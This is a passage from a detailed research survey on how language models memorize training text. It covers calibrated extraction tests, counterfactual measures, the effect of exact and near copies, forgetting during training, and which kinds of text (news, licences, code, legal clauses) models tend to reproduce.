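$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}$$

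where $s$ is the suspected passage and $W_1, \dots, W_N$ are the controls. The numerator is the passage's rank when ties count against it. If the passage were just another piece of unseen text, it would be equally likely to land at any rank, so it would come first out of 1,000 only once in 1,000 tests. A very small $\hat{p}$ therefore means that ordinary predictability is a poor explanation for the score.

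The tester sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 percent, the passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control.

Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its training cutoff. Every passage had a 50-token prefix.

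| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate for greedy decoding, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Suffix probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages that passed, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

About 24 percent of the apparent 10-token extractions were false positives (1.84 / 7.54), judging by how often the same test flags unseen text. With 50 tokens, false positives nearly disappear. The model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

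In the last two rows, raw matches seem to show ten times as much memorization with 10-token suffixes as with 50-token suffixes, but after calibration the shorter suffixes show less than half as much. Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so predictable that a memorized one stands out only if the model gives it a probability close to 1, whereas a memorized 50-token suffix stands out at a probability of one in 100,000.

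The comparison also helps identify bad prompts. When Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of the model to repeat a passage contained in the prompt, it succeeded on 70.1 percent of training passages and 70.6 percent of controls, so its success was not evidence of memorization. They also tried a published method that searches for a short string of odd tokens to make a model output a given sentence. With a slightly relaxed criterion for success, the method worked equally well on a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation and on a remark a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training.

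The controls must be as predictable as the suspected passage, or the threshold will be too low and the test will count guesses as memorization. They must also contain no old text, which makes the threshold too high and causes the test to miss memorized passages. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained old text. Removing them raised the measured memorization from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting, where a passage must beat every control.

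The test's sensitivity to contaminated controls is a problem for boilerplate. A new web page usually carries an old licence notice, and near-duplicates count as training text. A usable control would be a notice written from scratch after the training cutoff, which is rare. Many controls will therefore be contaminated, so the test will tend to miss memorized boilerplate.

Some researchers regard extraction as unreliable evidence of memorization because models can produce word-for-word completions of text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues answer that these researchers left near-duplicates of training text in the material they treated as unseen. This objection is fair, but it can't explain every case, because models do guess some text correctly. A matched comparison works without knowing how many completions come from near-duplicates and how many from guesses, because correct guesses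 also show up in the controls.

### Memorized but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They paired four books in its training data with later books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest score in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$.

These numbers are very small because each is the product of 50 probabilities. A suffix reaches $10^{-27}$ if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.29. In the matching control book, no 50-token stretch of new prose had a higher probability than that.

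By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and essentially none of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder. The threshold comes from a single book, so the method's false-positive rate is unknown and passages just above the threshold are weak evidence of memorization. But when Cooper and colleagues raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000, 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

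Very little of this text would appear in an output. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries to produce, which at a thousand tries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it exceeds the threshold and also appears within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies.

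### Training with and without the passage

The most direct way to find out what a passage did to a model is to train another model without it. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first term averages over models that trained on $x$, and the second over models that did not.

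Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per corpus, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models gave a score for every document. Training a separate pair of models for each document, one with it and one without, would be impractical, and the randomness of training would hide the effect.

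In RealNews, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. The near-identical notes on stock options scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39, because a model that leaves out a document may still train on its near-copies. If a document has ten near-copies, the probability that such a model trains on at least one of them is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 percent.

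Counterfactual memorization is thus a good measure for rare text but a poor one for boilerplate. For repeated text, the experimenter has to remove or add all the copies together. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab add them, using a moderate amount of compute. Starting from a checkpoint, they continue training two models on the same data, except that one also receives a chosen sequence at regular intervals. Any difference in how well the two models reproduce the sequence must come from those insertions, and varying the interval shows how the number of copies affects memorization.

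### Testing one suspected passage

Few people can train models to investigate a single passage. For someone with one suspected wire story or notice, a workable procedure would be:

1. If the corpus is public, search it for exact and near copies. Choose a 50-token suffix from the part the copies share, and a prefix from the same part if it is long enough.
2. Collect control passages of the same kind from after the training cutoff. For an agency story, use later stories from the same agency on similar subjects. Search the web for older versions of any control that scores suspiciously high. At least 99 controls are necessary for a false-positive rate of 1 percent.
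3. Decide on the prefix lengths and the scoring before looking at any results. If you plan to try several prefixes and keep the best score, do the same for every control.
4. Compute the probability of the suffix for the passage and the controls, and see where the passage ranks. If the provider shows only the model's output, sample many times and count the matches.
5. If the passage passes, work out how many tries a user would need to see it.

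Passing shows that the model memorized the passage or a close variant of it. It doesn't show which outlet's version the model trained on.

Failing the test shows much less than passing it. The prefix may have been too short, or the model may have memorized a version with a different ending. If the suffix never appears in 300 samples, its probability with that prompt is probably below 1 percent, but it might be higher with another prompt. Failure also doesn't show that the passage was missing from the corpus. OLMo 2 32B had trained on all 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the matched comparison, yet it failed the 50-token test on about 97 percent of them.

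## How memorization grows with the number of copies

Models do not memorize most of their training text, so the passages they do memorize must differ from the rest in some way. One way to study the effect of copies is to take passages that already occur many times in a corpus and test how often a model reproduces them. Researchers can also insert text a chosen number of times before training. This takes much more compute because it requires training a model, but it gives better evidence of whether repetition causes memorization.

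### Copies already in the corpus

A random sample of a corpus contains too few heavily repeated passages to show how memorization changes with the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a suffix array to find passages in the Pile with 2 to 900 copies, and sorted them by copy count into narrow groups. One group held passages with 6 to 8 copies, and another held passages with 724 to 861. They took 1,000 passages of each length from every group and ran the usual greedy test with a 50-token suffix.

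For the GPT-Neo models, the share of passages reproduced rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the copy count $C$:

$$\text{share reproduced} \approx a + b \log C$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. Doubling the copies adds about the same number of percentage points whether the count goes from 10 to 20 or from 400 to 800. In rare cases, the models reproduced passages that had only a few copies.

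Model size had a similar effect. Between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised memorization by 19 percentage points. Larger models' better guessing doesn't explain the increase, because larger versions of GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, did little better than smaller ones.

The size trend holds only within a family of models. The OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, memorized far less. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to deduplication or to other differences in the data.

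The main weakness of this evidence is that the copy counts were not assigned at random. A passage with 800 copies is usually a different kind of text from one with three, and may be easier to predict. This clearly distorted the results for T5, a family of models that learn to fill in missing words. T5 completed at least 6.2 percent of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1 percent of those with 159 to 196. The group with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space.

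The counts are also incomplete, because they include only exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30 percent of repeated passages in the Pile also have a near-duplicate that differs by at most four tokens. For 10 percent of the passages, there are as many of these near-duplicates as exact copies, so the true number of exposures is about twice the recorded number.

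### Output without a prompt

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text freely with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then counted how often 100-character strings from the training corpus appeared in the output. On average, a string with 10 copies in the corpus appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If strings appeared in proportion to their number of copies, it would appear 10 times as often.

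This steep rise is compatible with the gentler logarithmic curve because Carlini and colleagues counted how many passages cross a threshold, while Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a string appears in a model's output. A passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so raising each one from 0.80 to 0.92 makes a 50-token passage about 1,000 times as likely.

The models produced repeated strings much less often than those strings occur in the corpus, and they almost never produced strings that occur only once.

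Part of the thousandfold difference may arise because the text that people copy most is also easier to learn. Kandpal and colleagues also found that doubling the number of passes through the corpus roughly tripled the output of training strings at every copy count. If output grows as a power of the copy count, a thousandfold rise for ten times the copies implies an eightfold rise for twice the copies. Both changes double the model's exposures to a string, but the eightfold figure comes from comparing different strings. The gap is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a second pass also repeats all the other text.

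Kandpal and colleagues then examined an attack that generates a large amount of text and tries to pick out the parts copied from the training data. The attack scores each string by comparing the model's confidence in it with a measure of how easy the string is to predict, such as another model's confidence. The scores ranked training text above new text up to 90 percent of the time for strings heavily duplicated in the training data, but did little better than chance (50 percent) for strings that appeared there only once.

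Despite that average, a small minority of single-copy strings were clearly distinguishable from new ones. With the threshold set to flag only 0.1 percent of new strings, the best score flagged 10 percent of the single-copy strings and up to 60 percent of the heavily copied ones. Some of the flagged single-copy strings may have had near-copies in the corpus.

Deduplication made it harder both to extract training text from the model and to identify that text among the model's outputs. A model trained on deduplicated C4 produced about a twentieth as much training text as one trained on the original. Two of the three scores used to identify the remaining training text also became less effective, but the third, which compares the model with another model, worked almost as well as before.

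### Inserting text at chosen frequencies

To separate the effect of repetition from that of the text itself, researchers need to set the number of copies. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues randomly assigned book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They removed any matching documents from the training corpus, then inserted the copies between ordinary documents. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up less than 0.1 percent of the training text.

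Because the assignment was random, the passages with zero copies are an almost ideal matched comparison. Using passages from little-read books, Wei and colleagues tested how well the average token probabilities of the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, distinguished inserted passages from zero-copy ones. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies inserted | Separation from passages with no copies |
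|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

The passages in each row are the same kind of text, so their predictability can't explain the rise. This is the strongest evidence that repetition itself causes memorization. But the number of copies needed depends on the test. When the prompt contained a biography and enough surrounding detail, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in the missing personal details almost perfectly after 16 copies.

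The larger model memorized text from fewer copies, as in the GPT-Neo results. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

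Their results support this as a rule of thumb. They don't show that equal relative frequencies produce equal memorization, because the copy counts rise in steps of four while the corpora differ by a factor of five, so no two conditions have exactly the same relative frequency. The rule suggests another reason why a second pass through the corpus had a smaller effect in Kandpal and colleagues' results. A second pass doubles the exposures to a string but leaves its relative frequency unchanged.

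Diluting the corpus with documents from other years should reduce memorization of wire copy more than memorization of boilerplate. A limited number of subscribers run any particular agency story, so adding documents makes it a smaller share of the corpus. But the added documents also contain licences and cookie notices, so the relative frequency of such text may hardly change.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues inserted much longer texts. They mixed excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, with educational web pages. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, enough to fill the context window (the text the model can take into account at once). They chose 500 excerpts for each copy count from 1 to 128 and trained models on the resulting 83 billion tokens in a single pass.

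Substantial recall began at about 64 exposures for the 1-billion-parameter model, 32 for the 3-billion one and 16 for the 8-billion one. After 128 exposures, the largest model could reproduce 8,000 tokens exactly from the first 50 for 248 of the 500 excerpts. After eight exposures, it produced an exact 50-token match for only two.

Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorize a text after two or three exposures. Three thresholds are weak evidence for this estimate, and each could be off by nearly a factor of two because the copy counts double at each step. Extending the trend in a straight line on logarithmic scales gives an estimate closer to four. The estimate would also apply to a corpus of about 83 billion tokens, whereas developers now train on trillions. If dilution works as Wei and colleagues describe, a model of that size would need more copies in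 practice.

### What near-copies add

Counting only exact copies would make sense if near-copies contributed nothing to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured their contribution in units of exact copies. They generated artificial 100-token passages and gave existing models further training on text that contained each passage along with several altered versions. They then compared how strongly the models had memorized the original with the effect of a known number of exact copies. If $m$ altered versions have the same effect as $\nu$ exact copies, each is worth

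$$\rho = \frac{\nu}{m}$$

A value of 1 means that an altered version counts as much as an exact copy. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of each altered version ($\rho$) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
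| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording increases memorization much more than shared meaning does. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random is nonsense in places, but it adds as much to memorization as 0.43 of an exact copy, which is more than any of the paraphrases added. The paraphrases that added the most were those that kept the most of the original's word sequences. Replacing tokens had similar effects in three newer models.

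These values suggest a way to estimate how much a wire story adds to memorization. Suppose 40 outlets print a passage, one of them exactly and the others with about a tenth of the tokens changed in different places. If each altered version counts as 0.6 of an exact copy and the contributions add up, the passage has the effect of about 24 exact copies, although an exact search would find only one. Inserted text reduces memorization even less than changed tokens do, so a newspaper that inserts local details between the agency's sentences still adds a good deal to memorization.

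Near-copies are common even after deduplication. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose makers had removed near-duplicate documents. For passages with 1,000 exact copies, they estimated that there were another 4,000 versions within an edit distance of 14. If each counts 0.6 times as much toward memorization as an exact copy, the near-copies would together contribute more than twice as much as the exact copies. They extrapolated from a scan of 5 percent of the corpus, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. One source of near-copies was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ mainly in the name and a few facts.

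Template text differs from the text in the main experiments, where the replaced tokens were in different places in each version, so most versions still contained any given token of the original. In a template, the same fields change every time. A model trained on 40,000 hotel pages sees the fixed wording 40,000 times but sees Aldford's price only on the Aldford page. It should therefore learn the template very well without being able to reproduce any one page reliably. Shilov and colleagues' score covers the whole passage, so a high value can come from the fixed words alone.

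### Forgetting between exposures

Repeated copies of a text can strengthen a model's memory of it and can also restore anything the model lost while training on other text between the copies.

Wei and colleagues tested how the timing of copies during training affects memorization in 1-billion-parameter models. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized the text. When they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training.

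A simple model shows how forgetting could make relative frequency matter. Suppose each exposure adds an amount $a$ to the strength of a memory, and the memory then fades by a factor of $e^{-g/\tau}$ over the $g$ tokens before the next copy, where $\tau$ sets how slowly it fades. After many evenly spaced copies, the strength just after an exposure settles at

$$\frac{a}{1 - e^{-g/\tau}} \approx \frac{a\tau}{g}$$

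when $g$ is much smaller than $\tau$. With $C$ copies in a corpus of $N$ tokens, the gap $g$ is $N/C$, so the strength is proportional to $C/N$. A corpus five times as large then needs five times as many copies. Real training is less tidy, but this fits the direction of the dilution result.

The most detailed evidence on forgetting dates from September 2026. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia models at checkpoints throughout training. They compared memorized passages with more than five copies, memorized passages with up to five, and control passages that the models had not memorized. At each checkpoint they calculated how an update would change the model's penalty on a passage. The effect of an update $u$ is

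$$-\|\Phi\| \, \|u\| \cos(\Phi, u)$$

where $\Phi$ is the direction in which the penalty on the passage rises fastest, averaged over the update. The update $u$ is subtracted from the parameters. If the cosine, which measures alignment, is positive, the update makes the passage more likely. If it is negative, the model forgets some of the passage.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from memorized passages aligned more closely with the passages that produced them than updates from control passages did. Alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for heavily copied passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for controls. Each exposure to a heavily copied passage therefore pushed the model more directly towards reproducing it.

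Updates from the rest of the corpus were negatively aligned with those same passages from early in training. They kept overwriting the memory, mostly in the model's lower layers. For rare memorized passages, the alignment stayed near zero, and the memory could survive without much repetition. Larger models forgot less, which may be why they need fewer copies to memorize a passage.

Eichin and colleagues don't establish why common text is more exposed to interference. It may be because the words in stock phrases also appear in much ordinary writing that continues differently. They studied only 32 passages per group, left out code, and simulated updates at saved checkpoints because the original training records were incomplete. The pattern plausibly explains the need for repetition, but their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold in today's much larger models.

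### Where the copy count misleads

Models memorize some passages from very few copies. Carlini and colleagues found that the 6-billion-parameter model exactly reproduced some text that had only two copies. Most of this text was easy to complete, such as a regular list of definitions in code. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) compressed passages with a standard program to measure their internal repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. The models memorized the more repetitive passages after fewer exposures.

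Duan and colleagues also report that models can memorize complex text after one exposure and retain it. They followed passages from early in the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, and found no general decline in how closely the models' output matched them. Some passages seemed to disappear and then returned at a later checkpoint without another exposure. This contradicts the idea that memorized text fades steadily, but agrees with Eichin and colleagues' finding that other training hardly affects some rare memories.

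The two examples that Duan and colleagues print are less convincing. One is a chatroom bot's standard message telling Spanish speakers which channel to use, and the other is a website disclaimer about checking product claims with the manufacturer. Both look like boilerplate that would occur elsewhere in slightly different words. Duan and colleagues excluded passages that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but a stock message with a few changes could pass that filter. The model may sometimes be learning from near-copies when it seems to recover a memory without new exposure.

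A model can fail the test for verbatim memorization even on a passage with thousands of copies. Carlini and colleagues list such passages that the 6-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce, though many of its outputs differed only in unimportant characters. Larger models sometimes fail because they correct the text. For example, a conference notice in the Pile has "Kingdo" instead of "Kingdom". The smallest GPT-Neo model reproduced the mistake, while the two largest wrote the full word.

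Small numerical differences between computing setups can also change the results of exact tests. When Eichin and colleagues retested the passages on a published list of memorized Pythia text, 10 to 20 percent no longer passed, probably for this reason.

Position made the largest difference in these experiments. Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of their Gutenberg excerpts with unrelated text that varied from copy to copy. The table shows how much of a 500-token suffix the 8-billion-parameter model recovered, measured by the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18.

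| Exposures | Excerpt at the start of the window | Excerpt 4,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.888 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.181 |

The model had still learned from the displaced copies. Between 1 and 128 exposures, the probability it typically assigned to the correct token rose from about 1 in 82 to more than 1 in 4. For a 50-token passage, this raises the probability of verbatim generation from roughly $10^{-96}$ to $10^{-28}$, which is still far too low for the passage to be generated in practice.

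Models can also memorize text deep in the context window. Wei and colleagues inserted their texts at varying positions and found strong memorization. However, they put a marker for the start of a new document before each text, whereas Xu and colleagues' displaced excerpts, which were also much longer, followed other text without a break. If the missing break weakens memorization, a licence at the top of a file would be easier to extract than the same licence pasted halfway down, even with equal copy counts.

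## Which kinds of repeated text models reproduce

Experiments that insert chosen text into the training data show that repetition causes memorization, but not which repeated text a model memorizes from an ordinary corpus. The broadest survey of what models memorize this way is an early one, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). In it, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and used six scores to select 1,800 that looked memorized. Web searches and a check against the training data confirmed 604 of them, which they sorted by hand into categories that can overlap.

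| Kind of text | Passages |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items | 54 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Working web addresses | 50 |
| Named individuals outside the news | 46 |
| Promotional text | 45 |
| Random-looking strings | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
| Code | 31 |
| Configuration files | 30 |
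| Religious texts | 25 |

The remaining categories have 15 passages or fewer each.

News is the largest category, but its share depends on how the samples were generated. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, using the simplest sampling method, news made up 88 of the 191 memorized passages, or 46 percent. When it continued snippets of web pages, news made up 7 of 273, or 3 percent. The share for licences and notices varied much less, at 15 and 13 percent. The table is therefore useful for seeing what a model can memorize, but it doesn't reliably estimate the proportions.

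Some of these passages came from a single document, but the model still trained on them more than once. GPT-2's training went through the corpus about 12 times, and text can also repeat within a page. In a published archive of leaked emails, for example, each reply quoted the earlier messages, so a web address typed once could appear tens of times. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that each appeared in only one document, but between 10 and 311 times within it.

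### News

Many of the memorized news passages came from one American site, The Hill, and most of those were lists of headlines rather than reporting. The lists shared a template, with vertical bars between headlines, "ADVERTISEMENT" somewhere in the text, and "MORE" at the end. Each began with two words run together, such as "TrumpJesuit". Carlini and colleagues suspect that these oddities helped the model memorize the lists, since "TrumpJesuit" occurs nowhere else on the web and so has only one continuation.

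In *Memorization or Lucky Guesses*, Veerbeek, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4 and mT5, a multilingual Google model, reproduce excerpts from thousands of Dutch news articles, including standardized editorial boilerplate. The articles came from news sources in mC4, the multilingual corpus that Google built for mT5. Small outlets struggle to show that a model memorized their work, because their articles appear less often online and a model is unlikely to reproduce a whole one. Testing for short phrases that they print repeatedly is more likely to work.

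A phrase that a newspaper prints under every article is also better evidence of memorization than a common licence notice. Other publications have little reason to write the phrase, so a correct completion is harder to attribute to general predictability, and it points to one source.

To allow for lucky guesses, Veerbeek and colleagues compared the results with a post-training baseline, meaning text from after the models were trained. They also modelled memorization as a survival process. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live. In a completion test, the equivalent of a death can be the first word the model gets wrong. If $h_i$ is the risk of a first mistake at word $i$, the chance of completing $k$ words is

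$$S(k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - h_i)$$

A model with a 10 percent risk of a mistake at each word completes a 15-word phrase about 21 percent of the time. With a 2 percent risk, it does so 74 percent of the time. The method suits short boilerplate because it can use phrases that end before the model makes a mistake. A 15-word phrase completed without a mistake counts as surviving at least 15 words, just as a patient still alive when a medical study ends counts as surviving at least that long.

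The models were significantly more likely to complete repeated, publication-specific phrases verbatim. This is good evidence that repetition matters in real news pages as well as in experiments with inserted text. But a model that completes a newspaper's standard footer may not have memorized any of its articles.

The result is easier to interpret for mT5 than for GPT-4 because only mT5's training corpus is public. According to Techzine's *ChatGPT based on illegal sites, private data and piracy*, an investigation by the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* concluded that OpenAI had in all likelihood used mC4. But GPT-4 could equally have trained on the same Dutch pages from another crawl.

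Models can also memorize the articles themselves if they see them often enough. *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) studies GPT-2 models trained on articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. After 30 passes, the model had already memorized a substantial amount, though it was not yet overfitted (fitted so closely to its training text that it does worse on new text). A general Japanese model reproduced nothing of the article that the Nikkei model reproduced best after 60 passes. But dozens of passes through a specialized corpus give each article far more weight than syndication would in a general one.

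A news report with few copies in a general corpus can still affect a model trained on that corpus. Zhang and colleagues found that the RealNews documents with intermediate to high counterfactual memorization were most often reports of specific events, although a high score doesn't mean that a model could recite the report.

Memorization is also harder to detect in chatbots. Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic train their chatbots to refuse requests to continue news articles and also filter the output, so that memorized articles don't appear word for word. A chatbot that won't continue a news story may still have memorized it.

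None of these results separates agency copy from a newspaper's own reporting, so the claim that models memorize wire stories because many outlets print them is an inference from copy counts. The inference is reasonable for widely printed stories, since near-copies produce much of the memorization that exact copies do. In an earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on data into which they had inserted repeated sequences, then measured how well they could tell those sequences from unseen ones. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

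The inference is much weaker for the average story. The reprinted articles in the hand-labelled newspapers were each printed about six times, whereas in the insertion experiments, 8-billion-parameter models needed around 16 copies before memorization became clear. A direct test would compare agency stories with a newspaper's own stories of the same date and length. If repetition is the cause, the agency stories should score higher on memorization, and the gap should grow with the number of outlets that printed them.

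### Licences, notices and boilerplate code

The evidence is stronger for licences. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full MIT, Creative Commons and Project Gutenberg licences by letting GPT-2 continue from passages they had already found. Apache notices were also prominent among the passages that the much newer OLMo-2-1B completed. A model can predict some of this wording without having memorized it, but is unlikely to produce a complete licence that way.

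GPT-2 could also reproduce long passages of code, including 1,450 lines of one source file. But Carlini and colleagues could almost never recover the code's authorship notice or terms of use, often because these appeared above the code or in a separate file. A model can therefore memorize a program and a licence without memorizing that the licence applies to the program.

In *Research recitation*, GitHub's 2021 study of its coding assistant Copilot, Ziegler examined the suggestions that nearly 300 employees received during an internal trial. Copilot recited training code about once for every ten weeks that one person used it. Ziegler concluded that when Copilot recites code, it mostly quotes "code everybody quotes", and mostly at the beginning of a file.

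Programmers also put licence notices at the start of a file. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright* points out that matches became less likely as the programmer supplied more code. When a file is almost empty, the model has little to base its predictions on except how files usually start.

GitHub (2023) later reported matches in less than one percent of Copilot's suggestions, spread unevenly across uses. This is a rate per suggestion, while the earlier figure is a rate per week of use. Both figures come from GitHub, which sells Copilot, and describe models that are now several generations old.

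Programmers also repeat some code with slight changes, such as the standard steps for opening a file or showing a progress bar. Minkov's *Data Hound* studied this kind of boilerplate for eight common Java programming interfaces. The test files came from a dataset with no whole-file duplicates of the models' main training data, so correct predictions could not come from seeing the same file there. The table shows how often two models predicted the next token correctly.

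| Code to predict | SmolLM 135M | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Methods containing boilerplate | 67.0% | 80.1% |
| Other methods in the same files | 58.2% | 72.2% |
| Methods in files that use none of these interfaces | 53.0% | 67.9% |

Methods with boilerplate are clearly easier to predict, even compared with neighbouring methods in the same file. Memorization could explain this, but the code may also just have fewer plausible continuations.

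Minkov then gave three models 64 tokens of context from methods containing boilerplate and checked whether they produced the next 16 tokens exactly. The success rates were 3.3 percent for SmolLM 135M, 10.8 percent for StarCoder2 3B and 23.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Mellum. The study included no matching test on code without boilerplate, and 16 tokens is short enough that the models could have guessed many of the continuations without memorizing them. Boilerplate made up only about a fifth of the average method that contained it, so some of the tested passages probably had little or none.

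Minkov searched The Stack v2, the main source of training code, for 50 exact completions from each model, which gives some idea of how many were memorized. Minkov found word-for-word copies of 28 of SmolLM's completions, 22 of StarCoder2's and 13 of Mellum's. These are minimum figures, because the search tool did not cover the latest version of the dataset and Mellum had other, undisclosed sources. Mellum had the most exact completions but the fewest confirmed copies, so its 23.9 percent shouldn't be read as a memorization rate.

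### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much memorized text is repeated text. They used a public list of every passage for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens from the Pile, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They sorted these passages into recitation, reconstruction and recollection.

| Category | Rule | Example | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
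| Recitation | At least six copies | A court opinion explaining when a judge may decide a case without a trial | 86 |
| Reconstruction | Text that repeats or counts upwards | The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 |
| Recollection | Everything else | The opening of an encyclopedia entry on Revava, a West Bank settlement | 2 |

The cutoff of six copies was chosen by comparing how predictable memorized and unmemorized passages were to the model at each copy count. The difference was largest at six copies and almost vanished for heavily copied text. Cutoffs of more than one copy and more than ten copies were generally no better for predicting which passages the model would memorize.

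By their counts, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized about 1.87 million passages, of which 83.7 percent were recitation, 2.9 percent reconstruction and 13.3 percent recollection. The recited prose was largely web page boilerplate, religious text, software licences and other legal language. The recited code was mostly standard web page markup and scripts. One line of Java documentation, listing the methods every class inherits, had 18,963 copies.

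All three categories grew with model size. From the 70-million-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter one, recitation increased about fourfold, reconstruction less than twofold, and recollection more than thirteenfold. Reconstruction grew little because small models can already count. Because recollection grew so much, heavily copied text makes up a slightly smaller share of what larger models memorize.

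An arithmetic error probably explains the sudden late-training rise in reconstruction that Prashanth and colleagues also report, which they suggest was a breakthrough in learning templates. The percentages printed for the finished model don't match the counts beside them, and the counts show reconstruction falling slightly, from 3.01 to 2.95 percent.

In their statistical model, the number of copies had hardly any effect on memorization above five, which seems to conflict with the steady rise other researchers found as copies increase. But the model also accounted for how predictable the passage was to Pythia, and extra copies make a passage more predictable. Some of the effect of repetition may therefore have been attributed to predictability.

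### Statutes, court opinions and contracts

Legal text appears in both the recitation and the recollection examples. The passage on deciding cases without a trial had 86 exact copies, while a list of factors for deciding child custody had only two. Courts quote such lists whenever they apply them, so the wording is not rare. But this version has paragraph numbers such as "¶70" within the text, so an exact search would miss the same list with different numbers.

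The recollection category probably contains a fair amount of repeated text that wasn't counted as repeated. Prashanth and colleagues suggest instead that the model memorizes the small differences between versions, such as the numbering. They found that passages with many close matches were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. However, they identified close matches by comparing the prompts, and passages that open alike can continue differently, which makes any one continuation harder to produce. The insertion experiments are better evidence on near-copies because the researchers controlled how much of each copy changed.

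The GPT-2 survey and Prashanth and colleagues' categories don't separate contracts from other legal text, so predictions about contract clauses have to rely on what is known about copying in general. Models should memorize clauses that lawyers reuse unchanged much as they memorize notices. Clauses that lawyers rewrite as heavily as merger agreements should contribute much less to memorization, because a copy contributes less the more its wording changes. Some contracts are also private, so the web corpus may contain no copies of them.

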